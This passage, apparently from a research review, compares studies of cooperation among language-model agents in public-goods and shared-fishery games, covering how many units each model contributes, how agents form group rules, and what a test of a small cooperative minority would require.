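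In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. Gemini almost always contributed exactly its share. Each agent's payoff was now also compared with those in other groups, so an agent that caused its own group to fail could fall behind. This change already appeared in populations of seven or eight. At a risk of 10%, Qwen still did best.

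This calculation begins with a single newcomer, but the residents were already close to full cooperation, since Qwen agents typically contributed 18 of the 20 units needed from each player. If one Gemini agent contributes 20 and five Qwen agents contribute 18 each, the pool reaches 110 and misses the target of 120. At a risk of 90%, the Gemini agent can expect to keep 2 units and each Qwen agent 2.2. The newcomer loses little by contributing more because everyone is likely to lose almost everything anyway. Six Gemini agents would reach the target and keep 20 each. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors may face a much larger disadvantage.

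The models also did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does. Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners that never contributed. One player can't reach the target alone, but Qwen3-235B contributed about 30 units on average and Grok 4.20 about 31. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 8 and stopped almost completely once the target was out of reach. Agents that keep contributing whatever their partners do give those partners no reason to contribute, as zealots do among learners.

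### New rules without copying

Agents can also change their behaviour in response to what they see during the game. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents shared a stock of fish. Each agent began with a short altruistic or selfish principle, and populations were all altruistic, all selfish or mixed. The agents could see how others had fared, give up some of their own payoff to punish them, and vote on a rule for the whole group. No agent copied another's strategy, and only the text in each agent's context changed.

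Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. They measured how many rounds passed before the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved, up to a limit of 50. When fish grew back quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time, while the starting mix of agents accounted for 2%. DeepSeek-R1 populations often reached the 50-round limit, especially when all the agents started out selfish.

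A population without altruists can come to manage a resource well without a mutant or a cooperative newcomer, because its agents can propose better rules themselves. But survival time is an imperfect measure of cooperation. Some altruistic populations of smaller models ended early because their agents caught too little fish and starved.

### No direct test of a small minority

None of these studies placed a few cooperative agents in a large population of language-model agents that reliably defected.

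| Study | Year | Models | What changed | Cooperation at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, GPT-4o | Strategies, through advice | Each model's own level |
| Willis and colleagues | 2025 | ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Number of agents with each attitude | At least a third of agents cooperative or neutral |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | Seven, including DeepSeek-R1 | Context only | All altruistic, all selfish or mixed |
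| Zúñiga Bolívar | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, two Gemini models, GPT-5.4 Mini | Number of agents with each attitude | At least a third cooperative or neutral |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | 2026 | Four Chinese models | Number of agents with each attitude | At least a third cooperative or neutral |
| Willis and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini | Users' choice of model and attitude | Mixed |
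| Huynh and colleagues | 2026 | Five, including GPT-5.6 Luna | Share of agents using each model, by calculation | Contributing was common |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | System prompts | Not a cooperation game |

A direct test would need residents that keep defecting when a cooperator arrives, unlike most of the aggressive strategies in the twelve-agent populations. If a model rewrote prompts or advice during the test, the test would also need a neutral condition like Pilgrim and colleagues'. Otherwise, cooperation might spread from a few agents only because the model tends to write generous strategies.
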